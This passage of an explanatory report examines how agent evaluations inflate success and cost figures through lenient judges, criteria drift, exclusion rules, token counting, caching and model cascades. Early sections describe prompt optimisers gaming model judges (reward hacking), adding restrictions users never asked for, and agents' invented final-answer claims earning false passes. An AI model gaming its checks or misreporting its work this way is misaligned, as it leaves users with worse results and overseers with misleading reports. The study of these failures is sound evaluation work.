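| The pass rate fell after the change | 6 |
| The change told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The change added too many examples | 2 |
| The change replaced the rubric with a placeholder | 1 |
| The agent passed a canary case | 1 |

The safeguards caught less than the log indicates. The placeholder event is the deletion of the rubric, which Wahi says the software had accepted. The two rejections for too many examples came from a conflict in his own rules, since the Optimizer's instructions allowed three examples and the code allowed one.

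The six reversions are more persuasive. The Teacher had approved all six changes, and one of them cut a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Rerunning the cases revealed problems that reading the prompt had not. But this check works only when a bad change lowers the score, and in the vocabulary case the score rose.

### Evidence from other prompt optimisers

Wahi used one family of models, ran each measurement once on suites of 9 to 100 cases, and can't release the system. He recorded problems as he found them, so his report doesn't show how common they are. His later paper repeats the vocabulary case but adds no experiments with language models.

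The closest independent result comes from *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), in which a language model repeatedly revised essays in response to a model evaluator. The evaluator's scores rose while human scores fell. Each revision affected only one essay, but a rewritten prompt with the same fault would affect every later task.

*PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) found that optimisers often add restrictions nobody asked for, which it calls prompt hacking. Where the original prompt asked for at least 50 sentences, one optimised prompt asked for exactly 65. Other optimised prompts banned words that the original allowed. Such changes add a safety margin for passing the test, but they restrict the response without benefiting the user.

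A GPT-4.1 judge flagged 86% of the prompts from TextGrad, an existing optimiser, and 37% of those from Singhal and colleagues' own method. It also flagged 12.8% of the original, unoptimised prompts, so the researchers trust the difference between the methods more than the rates themselves. They did not have people check the flags.

The evidence for overfitting is weaker. Melcer and colleagues ran an optimiser for 100 steps and saw no sign of overfitting, though they found a shortcut in one of their best prompts. The task was a set of logic puzzles about who is lying, where the correct answer is occasionally "unknown". A language-model critic wrongly treated one puzzle as having a definite answer, and the rewritten prompt then stated that such puzzles always have one.

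The statement is false, but it also raised accuracy on held-out puzzles, because the agent had been answering "unknown" far too often. Testing on held-out puzzles can't reveal a shortcut that also works on them. The agent would still be wrong whenever a puzzle had no answer.

Han and Kim (2026) ran the most careful test, in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, and fixed their hypotheses and criteria in advance. They graded with code, so their results concern lenient scoring in general rather than judges in particular. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining information from several paragraphs, the initial prompt asked for only a single JSON object (structured text that other programs can read). It also set rules for citations, answer length and when to decline to answer. Three optimisers rewrote the prompt, but the score depended only on whether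 the answers were correct.

| | Initial prompt | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers, 200-token limit | 19.3% | 53.6% | 40.6% | 51.7% |
| No readable answer, 200-token limit | 0.7% | 27.5% | 47.0% | 13.9% |
| Correct answers, 1,024-token limit | 19.3% | 62.2% | 63.9% | 54.9% |
| Reasoning before the JSON, 1,024-token limit | 2.7% | 38.9% | 62.2% | 25.7% |

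The 200-token limit caused violations of the citation rule to rise by 10.7 to 41.6 percentage points, though the optimisers at first seemed to be the cause. The new prompts led the model to reason before answering, and many responses reached the limit before any answer appeared. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, that problem disappeared and accuracy rose further.

The improvement was therefore real, but the model often broke the instruction to return only JSON. The scoring code missed this because it searched for a JSON object anywhere in the response. A stricter program in a finished product would reject those responses. Reading the prompts wouldn't have done much to reveal the problem either, because they still contained the key phrase of the original requirement in 61 of 63 cases.

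Han and Kim also tried two simple safeguards, but neither met their goal of halving the new violations while losing no more than one point of accuracy. The stricter one rejected any prompt that did worse on any unscored requirement. It returned all nine HotpotQA runs to the initial prompt, losing the entire gain. In three of those runs, even the initial prompt failed the test when they evaluated it again, because one or two answers had changed.

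The other safeguard gave a score of zero to any response that broke a requirement. With GEPA and TextGrad, this produced far more valid JSON but lowered accuracy by 6 and 14 points respectively. MIPROv2 made no progress. Responses to the initial prompt broke the format rule on more than 90% of questions, so nearly all of them scored zero and the optimiser had few differences in score to learn from. Wahi's mechanical checks may also block useful changes, but he leaves how well his system improves agents to a separate paper.

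## How do developers come to count more runs as successes?

Developers can raise an agent's success rate by changing what they count as a success, without changing the agent's model or prompt. This can happen gradually and in good faith, because people often work out what they want from a system while grading it.

### Criteria that change during grading

In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues observed nine people who had built products with language models. GPT-3.5 Turbo had to extract up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets and describe each one in a sentence. The participants had up to 40 minutes to build checks for its outputs with a tool called EvalGen. A language model suggested criteria, which the participants could edit. It also wrote several versions of each check, either as code or as a prompt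 for a judge. Meanwhile, the participants marked outputs as good or bad, and the tool kept the versions that agreed best with their marks.

The participants changed their criteria as they used them to grade outputs, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria to fit the model's behaviour. For example, two of them required extracted entities to be proper nouns and at first rejected any output with an exception. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to pass those in which most of the entities were proper nouns. An output with two proper nouns and one common noun would then pass instead of failing.

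That change raises the pass rate whether or not it corrected a bad criterion. The original check was arguably stricter than the task, because the prompt asked for entities that appear in a source such as Wikipedia and didn't mention proper nouns. But the participants loosened the check only after seeing outputs that failed it, so they may have fitted their standard to what the model already did.

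Drift can also make a standard stricter, since each added criterion gives an output another way to fail. *Who Validates the Validators?* is a small qualitative study and doesn't measure the net effect on pass rates. In *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024), 15 practitioners refined criteria with a similar tool. The most common change was to make a criterion more specific (37%), though some participants broadened theirs.

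More grading time might not settle the criteria, because they depend partly on the outputs people have seen, and a new model produces new outputs. Shankar and colleagues compare this to teachers updating a rubric as they mark more assignments. Teachers can then regrade the earlier assignments. If a developer revises the criteria for a new agent without regrading the old one, the two agents' scores are based on different standards.

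Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, ask whether such changes are drift or overfitting to the outputs. Five dietitians, five maths teachers, ten lay users and five language models wrote criteria for answers to questions in nutrition or algebra. They started from the prompt alone, then revised their criteria after reading answers from three models.

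Some of the new criteria corrected faults. One answer about weight loss recommended diets that the researchers describe as potentially harmful, so a dietitian added a criterion ruling out paleo diets and carb cycling. Others described what an answer had already done well. After reading an answer that began by calling a cereal a poor choice, another dietitian required answers to state right away whether a product was an ideal choice, so the answer that inspired the criterion was certain to pass it.

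The dietitian who ruled out the two diets also added a requirement that matched the structure of an existing answer. The language models mostly wrote criteria from what the answers contained and, unlike the people, added none about missing or wrong content. Developers who have a model write a rubric from an agent's outputs may therefore get one that those outputs easily pass. Szymanski and colleagues leave open whether the changes to the criteria reflected mainly learning or overfitting. Their study compares the content of the criteria, so it can't show how much either would change a success rate.

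### Better ideas or kinder ratings?

If people rate a system more highly after an update, the system may have improved or the raters may have become more generous. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) tried to separate these explanations by having raters score one unchanged item twice.

Zhang and colleagues recruited 63 researchers at Duke University. Each researcher rated six AI-generated research ideas and one human-written idea from 0 to 10, then repeated the exercise a median of 23 days later. The human-written idea was the same both times, although the researchers didn't know this in advance. Between rounds, Zhang's team adjusted a language-model evaluator to match the first ratings and used it to choose the AI ideas for the second round.

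The average rating of the AI ideas rose by 0.29 points, but the rating of the unchanged idea rose by 0.44 points. Subtracting each researcher's change on the unchanged idea from their change on the AI ideas gives an average of −0.156 points, so the ratings show no improvement in the AI ideas relative to the unchanged one.

The design is better than the evidence it produced. The 0.44-point rise could be due to chance (P = 0.121), and the 95% confidence interval for the corrected change, −0.77 to +0.45, includes a real improvement larger than the original 0.29 points. Each person saw only one repeated idea, so familiarity could also explain the rise. If people rate an idea more highly because they have seen it before, subtracting that rise would unfairly lower the scores of new ideas.

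Zhang and colleagues conclude that the researchers' standards drifted while their priorities stayed stable, because the weight they gave to qualities such as originality and clarity did not change significantly. The evidence that individual raters are inconsistent is firmer. A rater's two ratings of the same idea agreed only moderately, and one person's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points before we could be confident that the change was more than noise. If people who grade agent runs are this inconsistent, a small rise in a human-graded success rate is weak evidence of a better agent.

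### Seven ways to loosen a definition

Settling the criteria still leaves several decisions open. The table gives a stricter and a looser version of each.

| Choice | Stricter | Looser |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wording | All extracted entities must be proper nouns | Most must be |
| Partial credit | A half-finished task counts as a failure | It counts as a success |
| Excluded runs | A run that crashes counts as a failure | It doesn't count at all |
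| Retries | One attempt per task | The best of three attempts |
| Pass threshold | At least 90% of the rubric's points | At least 80% |
| Judge version | A model that rejects doubtful runs | A model that accepts them |
| Evidence shown to the judge | Screenshots and actions | Screenshots and the agent's own final answer |

Suppose a developer runs an agent 100 times. It fully succeeds in 45 runs, partly succeeds in 12 and fails in 33. The other 10 end in environment errors, such as a test website that doesn't load.

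| What the developer counts | Calculation | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full successes, out of all runs | 45 / 100 | 45% |
| Full successes, leaving out environment errors | 45 / 90 | 50% |
| Full and partial successes, leaving out environment errors | 57 / 90 | 63.3% |

The agent is the same in all three rows. If its developer reported 45% for one version and 63.3% for the next, readers would see an 18-point improvement that came entirely from a change in how successes were counted. Giving half credit for partial successes would produce 56.7%.

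Leaving out the environment errors is often fair, since an agent can't use a website that is down. The calculation treats the 10 missing runs as if they would have succeeded at the same rate as the other 90. If the developer reran them, the result would be between 45% (if none succeeded) and 55% (if all did). The 50% is too high if the errors occurred mostly on difficult tasks, which might happen if those tasks take longer and give the website more time to fail.

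Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, publish an exclusion rule of this kind. They compare coding agents that have different sets of tools, and define the pass rate as

pass rate = passes / (passes + failures),

with environment failures left out. But they limit what can go unpunished. A run that exceeds the 60-minute limit counts as a failure. So does one in which the agent's edits prevent the evaluators from installing the hidden tests. Without such limits, a developer could reclassify many ordinary failures as environment errors. In the example above, if 4 of the 10 errors were really timeouts, the success rate would be 45 out of 94, or 47.9%. Readers can judge an exclusion rule when the developer states it, applies it to every agent and reports how many runs it removed.

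Retries can add wrong passes as well as real successes. If an agent can't do a task and the judge passes 20% of failed runs, a single attempt has a 20% chance of a wrong pass. If the developer allows three attempts and counts the task as done when the judge passes any of them, the chance rises to 49% (1 − 0.8³). This assumes the judge's mistakes are independent. They probably aren't when the attempts look alike, so the actual increase would be smaller.

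A related problem occurs when a system uses a judge to choose its answer and the same judge then grades it. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, demonstrated this with search systems. They reordered the results of 60 systems from a public competition using a language-model judge's relevance grades. This improved the results according to human assessors, but the judge's grades greatly overstated their quality. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 on a ranking measure with a maximum of 1 when the judge supplied the grades, but only 0.68 to 0.72 when people did. An agent that makes several attempts and submits the one the judge grades highest could have the same problem.

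### The same runs under a different judge

In *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), Xue, Qi and colleagues tested six web agents on 300 tasks across 136 live websites. At least two people graded each run, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers also graded the runs with WebJudge, their own judging method, using first GPT-4o and then o4-mini as the underlying model.

| Agent | People | WebJudge with GPT-4o | WebJudge with o4-mini |
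| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 39.8% | 30.0% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 34.7% | 27.0% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 40.1% | 26.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 35.8% | 24.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 59.7% | 47.3% |
| OpenAI Operator | 61.3% | 71.8% | 58.3% |

As the judge, GPT-4o gave every agent a higher success rate than people did, and o4-mini gave every agent a lower one. A developer who switched from o4-mini to GPT-4o would see scores rise by 8 to 14 points. Random variation doesn't explain this increase, because when Xue and colleagues ran the GPT-4o version three times, the standard deviation of an agent's success rate was at most 1.8 points.

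The two versions' overall agreement with people was nearly the same, at 83.6% for GPT-4o and 85.7% for o4-mini, so it didn't reveal the gap in success rates. Switching from o4-mini to GPT-4o could even look like a correction, because o4-mini is too strict with all six agents.

A developer may not know that the judge has changed. Dietz and colleagues warn that providers can update models or retire old versions without notice. An evaluator who can no longer run the old version can use the new judge to grade both the new agent and saved runs from the old one. Dietz and colleagues recommend rechecking a judge against human labels whenever its model may have changed.

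A judge's verdicts also depend on the evidence it receives. Xue and colleagues found that agents' final answers often contained invented claims that led to wrong passes. WebVoyager's judge reads these answers, while WebJudge doesn't. On the five agents that both methods could grade, with GPT-4o as the underlying model, WebVoyager's method agreed with people on 74% of runs and WebJudge on 83%. The final answer probably explains only part of that difference, because the methods also use different instructions and WebJudge selects the most relevant screenshots instead of reading them all.

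### What independent grading finds

Before Xue and colleagues' study, the developers of Browser Use and Operator had reported success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager. In the new study, people judged 30.0% of Browser Use's runs and 61.3% of Operator's to be successful. The agents were doing different tasks in the new study, so the lower rates don't show that most of the reported successes were false.

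The new tasks were harder, and the researchers told the agents not to use Google Search. To see how much this could matter, they built a simple agent that searched Google and opened one of the results. People judged that it succeeded on 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks but only 22% of a sample of the new ones. Xue and colleagues also suggest that WebVoyager's lenient judge may have contributed to the high reported rates, including Browser Use's. Regrading the original WebVoyager runs would show how much the judge contributed, but they graded new runs instead.

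Later tests on the same 300 tasks also gave results far below 90%. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 22 evaluations, using SeeAct and Browser Use with 12 language models. The best result was 42.3%, for SeeAct with GPT-5, and Browser Use reached at most 40.0%. These results support the view that the tasks are much harder than WebVoyager's, but they don't show whether the earlier runs' grading was wrong.

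Regrading the same runs can also raise a success rate. Xue and colleagues reproduce results from AgentRewardBench, where experts graded runs that the benchmarks' own code had scored. In all 11 combinations of model and benchmark, the experts passed more runs than the code. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, the code passed 30.8% of runs and the experts passed 55.1%. Replacing such code with a more lenient grader would raise the success rate, and much of the increase would come from runs that had in fact succeeded.

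None of these studies shows a developer loosening a definition in order to report a better result. Shankar et al. and Szymanski et al. show that people revise criteria after seeing outputs, but their participants weren't trying to raise a published score. The WebJudge comparison shows that the choice of judge matters, but not that anyone chose a judge for its leniency. The evidence that these choices can change a success rate by ten points or more is much stronger than the evidence of intent. Intent can't be inferred from success rates alone, and it takes an audit to distinguish a looser standard from a model that has learned to exploit a fixed rubric.

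Definitions of success can also loosen because people look mainly for checks that are too strict. When participants in Shankar and colleagues' study reviewed their finished checks, eight of the nine mainly looked at outputs that a check had failed, to see whether it should have passed them. This kind of review misses outputs that the checks wrongly passed.

Suppose 50 of 100 runs really succeeded, but a judge wrongly fails 10 of them and wrongly passes 10 of the others. The judged success rate is still 50%, the correct rate. If the developer rereads only the failed runs and corrects the 10 mistakes among them, every correction is justified, but the success rate rises to 60% because the 10 wrongly passed runs still count as successes.

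## How does the way tokens are counted change the reported cost?

Developers usually calculate an agent's cost from its tokens, and providers charge different prices for different kinds of token. Two developers who count tokens differently can therefore report very different costs for the same run, or disagree about which of two agents is cheaper.

### Why agents reread their own history

At each step of a task, the agent's software sends the model its instructions, the task and everything that has happened so far. The model returns the next action. At the following step, the software sends all of that again, along with the result of the action, because the model retains nothing from the earlier request.

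Suppose the instructions take up 10,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000. Over 20 steps, the model reads 580,000 tokens of input, although the last prompt contains only 48,000. Over 40 steps, it reads 1.96 million. Doubling the number of steps more than triples the input because the later prompts are longer.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues from GitHub. On average, the agents used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a model answering a single coding question and 1,200 times as many as a chat about code. The paper's abstract gives 1,000 times for both. Most of the extra tokens were input tokens.

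Providers make this rereading cheaper with prompt caching. They store their calculations for the start of a prompt and reuse them when a later request begins with exactly the same text. A bill can then contain four kinds of token:

- Fresh input is prompt text that the provider processes at the normal price.
- Cache writes are prompt text that the provider processes and also stores. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price for text that it stores for five minutes.
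- Cached input, also called cache reads, is stored text that a later request reuses. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price.
- Output is the text that the model generates, and it usually has the highest price.

Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, checked the two cache prices against the charges for 2,848 runs of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Calculations using those prices matched the typical run's charge to within about 1%. The paper's average token counts and cost shares imply that an output token cost about five times as much as a fresh input token.

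At these prices, writing a token to the cache once costs about as much as reading it back 12 or 13 times, so the largest cost depends on the run's length. Weinberger and Hozez's runs averaged between four and five turns (a turn is one message from the model). Cache writes made up 44% of their cost, cache reads 35% and output 10%. In a case study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Bai and colleagues, cache reads were the largest cost at every stage. Their runs were probably longer, since the one they traced in detail took 31 rounds.

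### What caching saves

*Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) measured the savings from caching on agents that searched the web to answer research questions. Each agent had a system prompt, or standing instructions, of 10,000 tokens. For a baseline without caching, the researchers put a unique identifier at the start of the prompt so that its opening never matched stored text.

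In the configuration selected for each model, caching reduced cost by 80% for GPT-5.2, 79% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 46% for GPT-4o and 41% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A timestamp at the start of the system prompt would prevent caching, just as the identifier used in the tests did. For GPT-5.2, that one line could make an agent about five times as expensive without changing what it does.

These savings apply to an agent whose instructions are already in the cache. Before each test, Lumer and colleagues sent warm-up requests to store the prompt and recorded the tokens for those writes separately from the test runs. The effect of leaving out these writes depends on the number of requests in a session. The table shows the saving on a 10,000-token system prompt alone, at Anthropic's prices.

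| Requests in the session | Prompt already stored | First request has to store it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 90% | 52% |
| 20 | 90% | 84% |

Caches last from five minutes to 24 hours, depending on the provider and settings. A developer whose agent runs constantly will rarely pay to store its instructions again, but one whose agent runs twice a day may pay every time and should expect a smaller saving than in the study.

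Caching can also lower cost while delaying the response. Caching the whole conversation cut GPT-4o's cost by 48%, but the first token of its reply arrived 9% later than without caching. Caching only the system prompt saved nearly as much money and made the first token arrive 31% sooner. Lumer and colleagues think the slowdown came from storing search results that the agent would not reuse in other sessions.

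### One formula, three rankings

Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues (2026), in *HPCAgent-Bench*, a benchmark for agents that speed up scientific and machine-learning code, express the different ways of counting with one formula:

cost = w_in × T_in + w_cache × T_cache + w_out × T_out.

T_in, T_cache and T_out are the numbers of fresh input, cached input and output tokens. The w terms are weights, and the researchers use three sets of them. The "billed" set counts cached input at a tenth of the normal rate, the "effective" set leaves it out, and the "total" set counts it in full.

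Two invented agents do the same task. Agent A works in many small steps and uses 100,000 fresh, 900,000 cached and 20,000 output tokens. Agent B reads more at once and uses 250,000 fresh, 100,000 cached and 30,000 output tokens. The table gives their costs in thousands of weighted tokens.

| Weighting | w_in, w_cache, w_out | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Billed | 1, 0.1, 1 | 210 | 290 |
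| Effective | 1, 0, 1 | 120 | 280 |
| Total | 1, 1, 1 | 1,020 | 380 |

Agent A is cheaper than agent B under the first two weightings but costs more than twice as much under the third. The ranking changes when a cached token costs a fifth as much as a fresh one. Below that price, A's rereading costs little enough that A is cheaper overall.

The "billed" weights only approximate a real bill. Output has the same weight as fresh input, although it usually costs more, and cache writes have no separate weight. If output cost five times as much as fresh input, A would cost 290 and B 410, so A would still be cheaper.

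Other published weights would reverse the order of A and B. According to Budanaz and colleagues, Yu and Yang's *Evolving Ensemble of Agents* (2026) counts cached input, fresh input and output in the ratio 1:2:12. If a fresh token counts as 1, A costs 670 and B 480.

The choice of weights also changed the result of a comparison between two kinds of agent software, Claude Code and OpenHands. Budanaz and colleagues ran the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B on 20 tasks with both. With the effective weights, OpenHands cost 1.04 times as much as Claude Code, a difference small enough to be chance. The difference was also not statistically significant with the billed weights, which are the benchmark's default. With the total weights, however, Claude Code cost 2.34 times as much as OpenHands. A developer who reported only total tokens would have claimed a large saving, most of which came from not resending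 cached text.

For a user who pays a provider, the right weight for each type of token is that provider's price for it. Total tokens can still be a useful measure of how much text the model handled, but they are a poor estimate of the bill when most of the input is cached. Budanaz and colleagues publish all three token counts for every task, so readers can apply their own prices.

Even with the right weights, one run per task gives a noisy estimate of cost. Bai and colleagues ran every agent four times on each problem, and on average the most expensive run cost about twice as much as the cheapest. In extreme cases, one run used 30 times as many tokens as another on the same problem.

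Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents more often viewed and edited the same files again. Agents also predicted their own token use poorly. The correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39, and every model tended to underestimate.

Budanaz and colleagues calculate that a comparison on 40 tasks, with one run of each agent per task, can reliably detect a cost difference only if one agent costs at least about 1.4 times as much as the other. By the same formula, the threshold for 20 tasks is about 1.6 times. A reported saving of 10% from a test this small could easily be due to chance.

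### Fewer tokens and a higher bill

Several tools are designed to make coding agents cheaper by shortening the text the agents read, such as search results and test logs. The tools' developers usually report the share of tokens removed. Weinberger and Hozez, of the company PointFive, tested whether removing tokens lowers the bill.

The researchers ran Claude Code on 103 tasks in seven code repositories, using three Claude models. Each task ran without any tool and with each of three tools, RTK, RTK-ML and Headroom. All four runs started from identical copies of the code and took place in random order. This gave 712 runs per setup, or 2,848 in total. The costs are the charges recorded for each run, which the researchers checked against the token counts and Anthropic's prices.

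| Setup | Tool output removed (estimate) | Change in cost | 95% confidence interval | Tasks done correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No tool | none | none | | 96.2% |
| RTK | 1.3% | −2.7% | −5.6% to −0.1% | 96.4% |
| RTK-ML | 38.4% | +6.8% | +2.8% to +11.3% | 97.5% |
| Headroom | unknown | +48.4% | +42.3% to +55.0% | 97.8% |

RTK-ML removed more than a third of the text that commands and searches returned, yet the agent cost more to run. The differences in success were small enough to be due to chance.

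The possible saving was small because tool output accounted for only about 3.3% of the cost in a breakdown of 1,212 sessions. Removing 38.4% of that output would save about 1.3% at best. Claude Code's own instructions and tool definitions, which it sends with every request, accounted for about 75%, and none of the three tools can shorten them. Weinberger and Hozez estimate that any tool of this kind could save at most about 5% on these tasks.

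A few extra turns can cancel a saving that small, because each turn resends the whole prompt. With RTK-ML, the average run took 4.69 turns instead of 4.46. In the runs the researchers analysed stage by stage, the agent spent less on searching but more on diagnosis, editing and testing, and it made its first edit about one turn later. The shortened output may have left out details that the agent then had to look up again.

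That explanation fits the pattern but isn't proven, and one result suggests it is incomplete. On 87 of the 100 tasks analysed for Claude Haiku 4.5, RTK-ML removed less than 0.1% of the tool output, so missing text is very unlikely to have caused extra turns on those tasks. Across all 100 tasks, the correlation between the share of text removed and the change in cost was only 0.15, with a confidence interval that included zero. The study is therefore good evidence that the token reduction didn't predict a saving, but weaker evidence that the reduction itself raised the cost.

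The four setups were also run close together, typically 11 seconds apart. The cache lasted five minutes, so one run could have reused text whose storage was charged to an earlier run. The random order should prevent this from favouring any setup, and Weinberger and Hozez found no sign that order affected cost.

Shortening text can also break the agent's work. In an earlier experiment, RTK-ML turned search results into a ranked summary, and the agent passed the summary to a command that counted lines. The command was designed for the original format, so it returned wrong answers. Tool-output tokens fell by 40%, but the success rate was 93.3%, compared with 100% for the other setups. The researchers fixed this fault before the main experiment.

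A separate test gave a model one attempt at each of 40 coding problems. Shortening the code it read cut the cost by 59%, but the number of edits that could be applied fell from 27 to 15. The model had to mark where each edit belonged by quoting the original code exactly, and the shortened version had altered or dropped the passages it needed to quote.

Such tools may save more money in everyday use. In 41 interactive sessions with developers, the text that a tool could shorten accounted for roughly 30% of estimated cost, compared with 6% in the benchmark runs. Weinberger and Hozez didn't measure whether the tools saved money in those sessions.

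### The opposite result on another agent

Headroom had the worst result on Claude Code, where it raised costs by 48.4%. Weinberger and Hozez then tried it on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, using GPT-5.6 Luna on 40 tasks. It lowered costs by 12.5%, or by 14.4% when they added 12 tasks from an earlier pilot. The agent completed 39 of the 40 tasks both with and without Headroom.

But total running time rose by 239%. A developer who reported only cost would have called this an improvement, but users waiting for the agent to finish would probably have disagreed.

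The two cost figures weren't obtained in quite the same way. Codex doesn't report what the provider charged, so the researchers calculated its costs from token counts and list prices. This difference is unlikely to explain a change from a 48% increase to a 12% decrease.

Compression doesn't explain it either, because Headroom's own counter recorded zero compressed tokens on both agents. On Codex, the saving came from fewer fresh and cached input tokens, but the researchers couldn't see why Headroom had that effect. A developer can't assume that a saving measured on one agent will carry over to another.

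### Why different models' tokens don't match

Before a model reads a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens. A token is not a standard unit of text, because model families generally use different tokenizers. A word that is one token for one model may be two or three for another.

A model with a lower price per token can cost more for the same text. Suppose a set of documents comes to 1 million tokens for one model, at $3 per million, and 1.3 million tokens for another, at $2.50 per million. Reading the documents costs $3.00 with the first model and $3.25 with the second.

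This affects the comparison of models by Bai and colleagues. On the same tasks, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5. Some of that gap may come from the tokenizers, but counts of file actions, which don't depend on a tokenizer, show that behaviour explains part of it. On the 230 problems that all eight models solved, GPT-5 viewed and edited files less often than Kimi-K2, and around half of Kimi-K2's file actions repeated an earlier action on the same file.

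Percentage changes in token counts are more reliable than the counts themselves if the same tokenizer produces both counts being compared. Weinberger and Hozez based their 38.4% figure on counts from an OpenAI tokenizer, although Claude models read the text. Claude's tokenizer would probably give a similar percentage, but multiplying the OpenAI counts by Anthropic's prices would give the wrong cost.

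Counting characters or bytes avoids the choice of tokenizer but can still distort the result. In a small test, a tool that shortens an agent's prose cut the text's bytes by 25.8% but its tokens, by the provider's count, by only 22.6%.

Even a single provider's token counts can include different things for different models. For Claude Sonnet 5, the reported output tokens seemed to include the model's hidden reasoning, and the four kinds of token accounted for the whole charge. For Haiku 4.5, the reported output seemed to leave the reasoning out, since the charges implied another 750 to 1,280 output tokens per run on top of about 780 reported. Comparing the two models' reported output would therefore make Haiku look more concise than it was.

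### Filling in missing numbers

When logs are incomplete, evaluators have to make assumptions about token counts. *NatureBench* (2026), which tests coding agents on 90 research problems from scientific papers, lacked complete output token counts for five of the models in its cost table. It estimated those counts from the text in the logs, at four characters per token, and marked the estimates with an asterisk.

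Four characters per token is a rule of thumb for English. If an agent writes mostly code and its tokens average three characters, then 300,000 characters contain 100,000 tokens, but the estimate would be 75,000. The estimate also leaves out any reasoning that the logs don't contain.

An error of that size usually affects the reported cost less than how cached input is counted. Kimi K2.6 used an average of 13.3 million input tokens per task in *NatureBench* and generated an estimated 85,000 output tokens. The table gives the cost in millions of fresh-token equivalents, assuming that output costs five times as much as fresh input and cached input costs a tenth as much.

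| Assumption | Cost |
| --- | --- |
| All input charged at the cache rate | 1.8 |
| The same, with output a third higher than estimated | 1.9 |
| All input charged at the full rate | 13.7 |

The output correction adds about 8%, while charging all input at the full rate makes the cost nearly eight times as high. The true cost lies between the extremes, because the provider can reuse text only after the agent has read it once. *NatureBench* avoids guessing how much input was reused where its logs separate fresh input, cache reads and cache writes. It still omits some charges that the logs don't show, including cache storage fees and OpenAI's surcharge for long prompts, so some of its costs may be too low.

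*HPCAgent-Bench* instead assumes that every prompt token that was also in the previous request is cached. That is reasonable when requests follow each other quickly, but a slow test suite can run for longer than a five-minute cache lasts. At Anthropic's prices, storing the history again costs 12.5 times as much as reading it from the cache, and the formula would leave out the difference.

Price assumptions can matter more than token counts. If a developer runs an agent on a provider's free tier and records its cost as $0, it will look cheaper than any paid competitor, however many tokens it uses. List prices also vary widely between models. In *NatureBench*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro used slightly more input per task than GPT-5.4, but its estimated cost was $0.15, compared with $4.14 for GPT-5.4.

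## How does routing between models change the cost, latency and success figures?

Prices differ so much between models that developers can save money by giving easy tasks to cheap models and keeping expensive models for hard ones. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) describes two ways to do this. A router picks one model based on the task, before any model has answered. A cascade tries a cheap model first, checks its answer, and passes the task to a stronger model if the answer seems inadequate. Many products combine the two.

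A cascade often uses a language-model judge as its check. The judge's mistakes then change what the system does and how much it costs to run, as well as the success rate the developer reports.

### A cascade of 100 tasks

Suppose a cheap model costs $0.10 per task and solves 60 of 100 tasks. A strong model costs $1 per task and solves 75% of the tasks that reach it. The judge is free and never rejects a correct answer. The table compares a perfect judge with one that passes 20% of wrong answers.

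| | Perfect judge | Lax judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers accepted from the cheap model | 0 | 8 |
| Tasks that reach the strong model | 40 | 32 |
| Tasks that the strong model solves | 30 | 24 |
| True successes | 90 | 84 |
| Total cost | $50 | $42 |
| Successes reported if the same judge grades the results | 90 | 93.6 |

The lax judge accepts 8 wrong answers, so those tasks never go to the strong model. The system spends $8 less than with the perfect judge and solves six fewer tasks. If the lax judge also grades the final answers, it passes the 84 correct ones, the same 8 wrong ones, and on average 1.6 of the strong model's 8 failures. The reported success rate is therefore higher than with the perfect judge, although the true rate is lower.

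The lax judge also has a lower cost per true success, at $0.50 compared with $0.56. But the perfect judge's six extra successes cost $1.33 each, which is worth paying if a failure costs the user more than that. A developer needs to know both the total cost and the number of true successes to make this choice.

Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026), in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, work out when a cascade saves money at all. Their paper is mainly analytical and uses hypothetical prices. If the judge accepts a share a of the cheap model's answers, the average cost per task is

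cost = cheap price + (1 − a) × strong price.

This is less than the strong model's price only if a is greater than the cheap model's price divided by the strong model's price. In the example above, the judge has to accept more than 10% of the cheap model's answers. Below that, calling the strong model every time would be cheaper and faster.

The strong model's overall success rate is a poor predictor of what it adds to a cascade, because it gets only the tasks on which the judge rejects the cheap model's answer. In one of Elbakoury and colleagues' examples, half the tasks are easy and half are hard. The cheap model solves all the easy tasks and none of the hard ones, while the strong model solves all the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones, or 60% overall. A perfect judge sends the strong model only the hard half. Applying the 60% rate to that half would predict that the cascade solves 80%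 of tasks (50% + 0.5 × 60%), but it solves 60% (50% + 0.5 × 20%), the same as the strong model alone.

### How much a router can save

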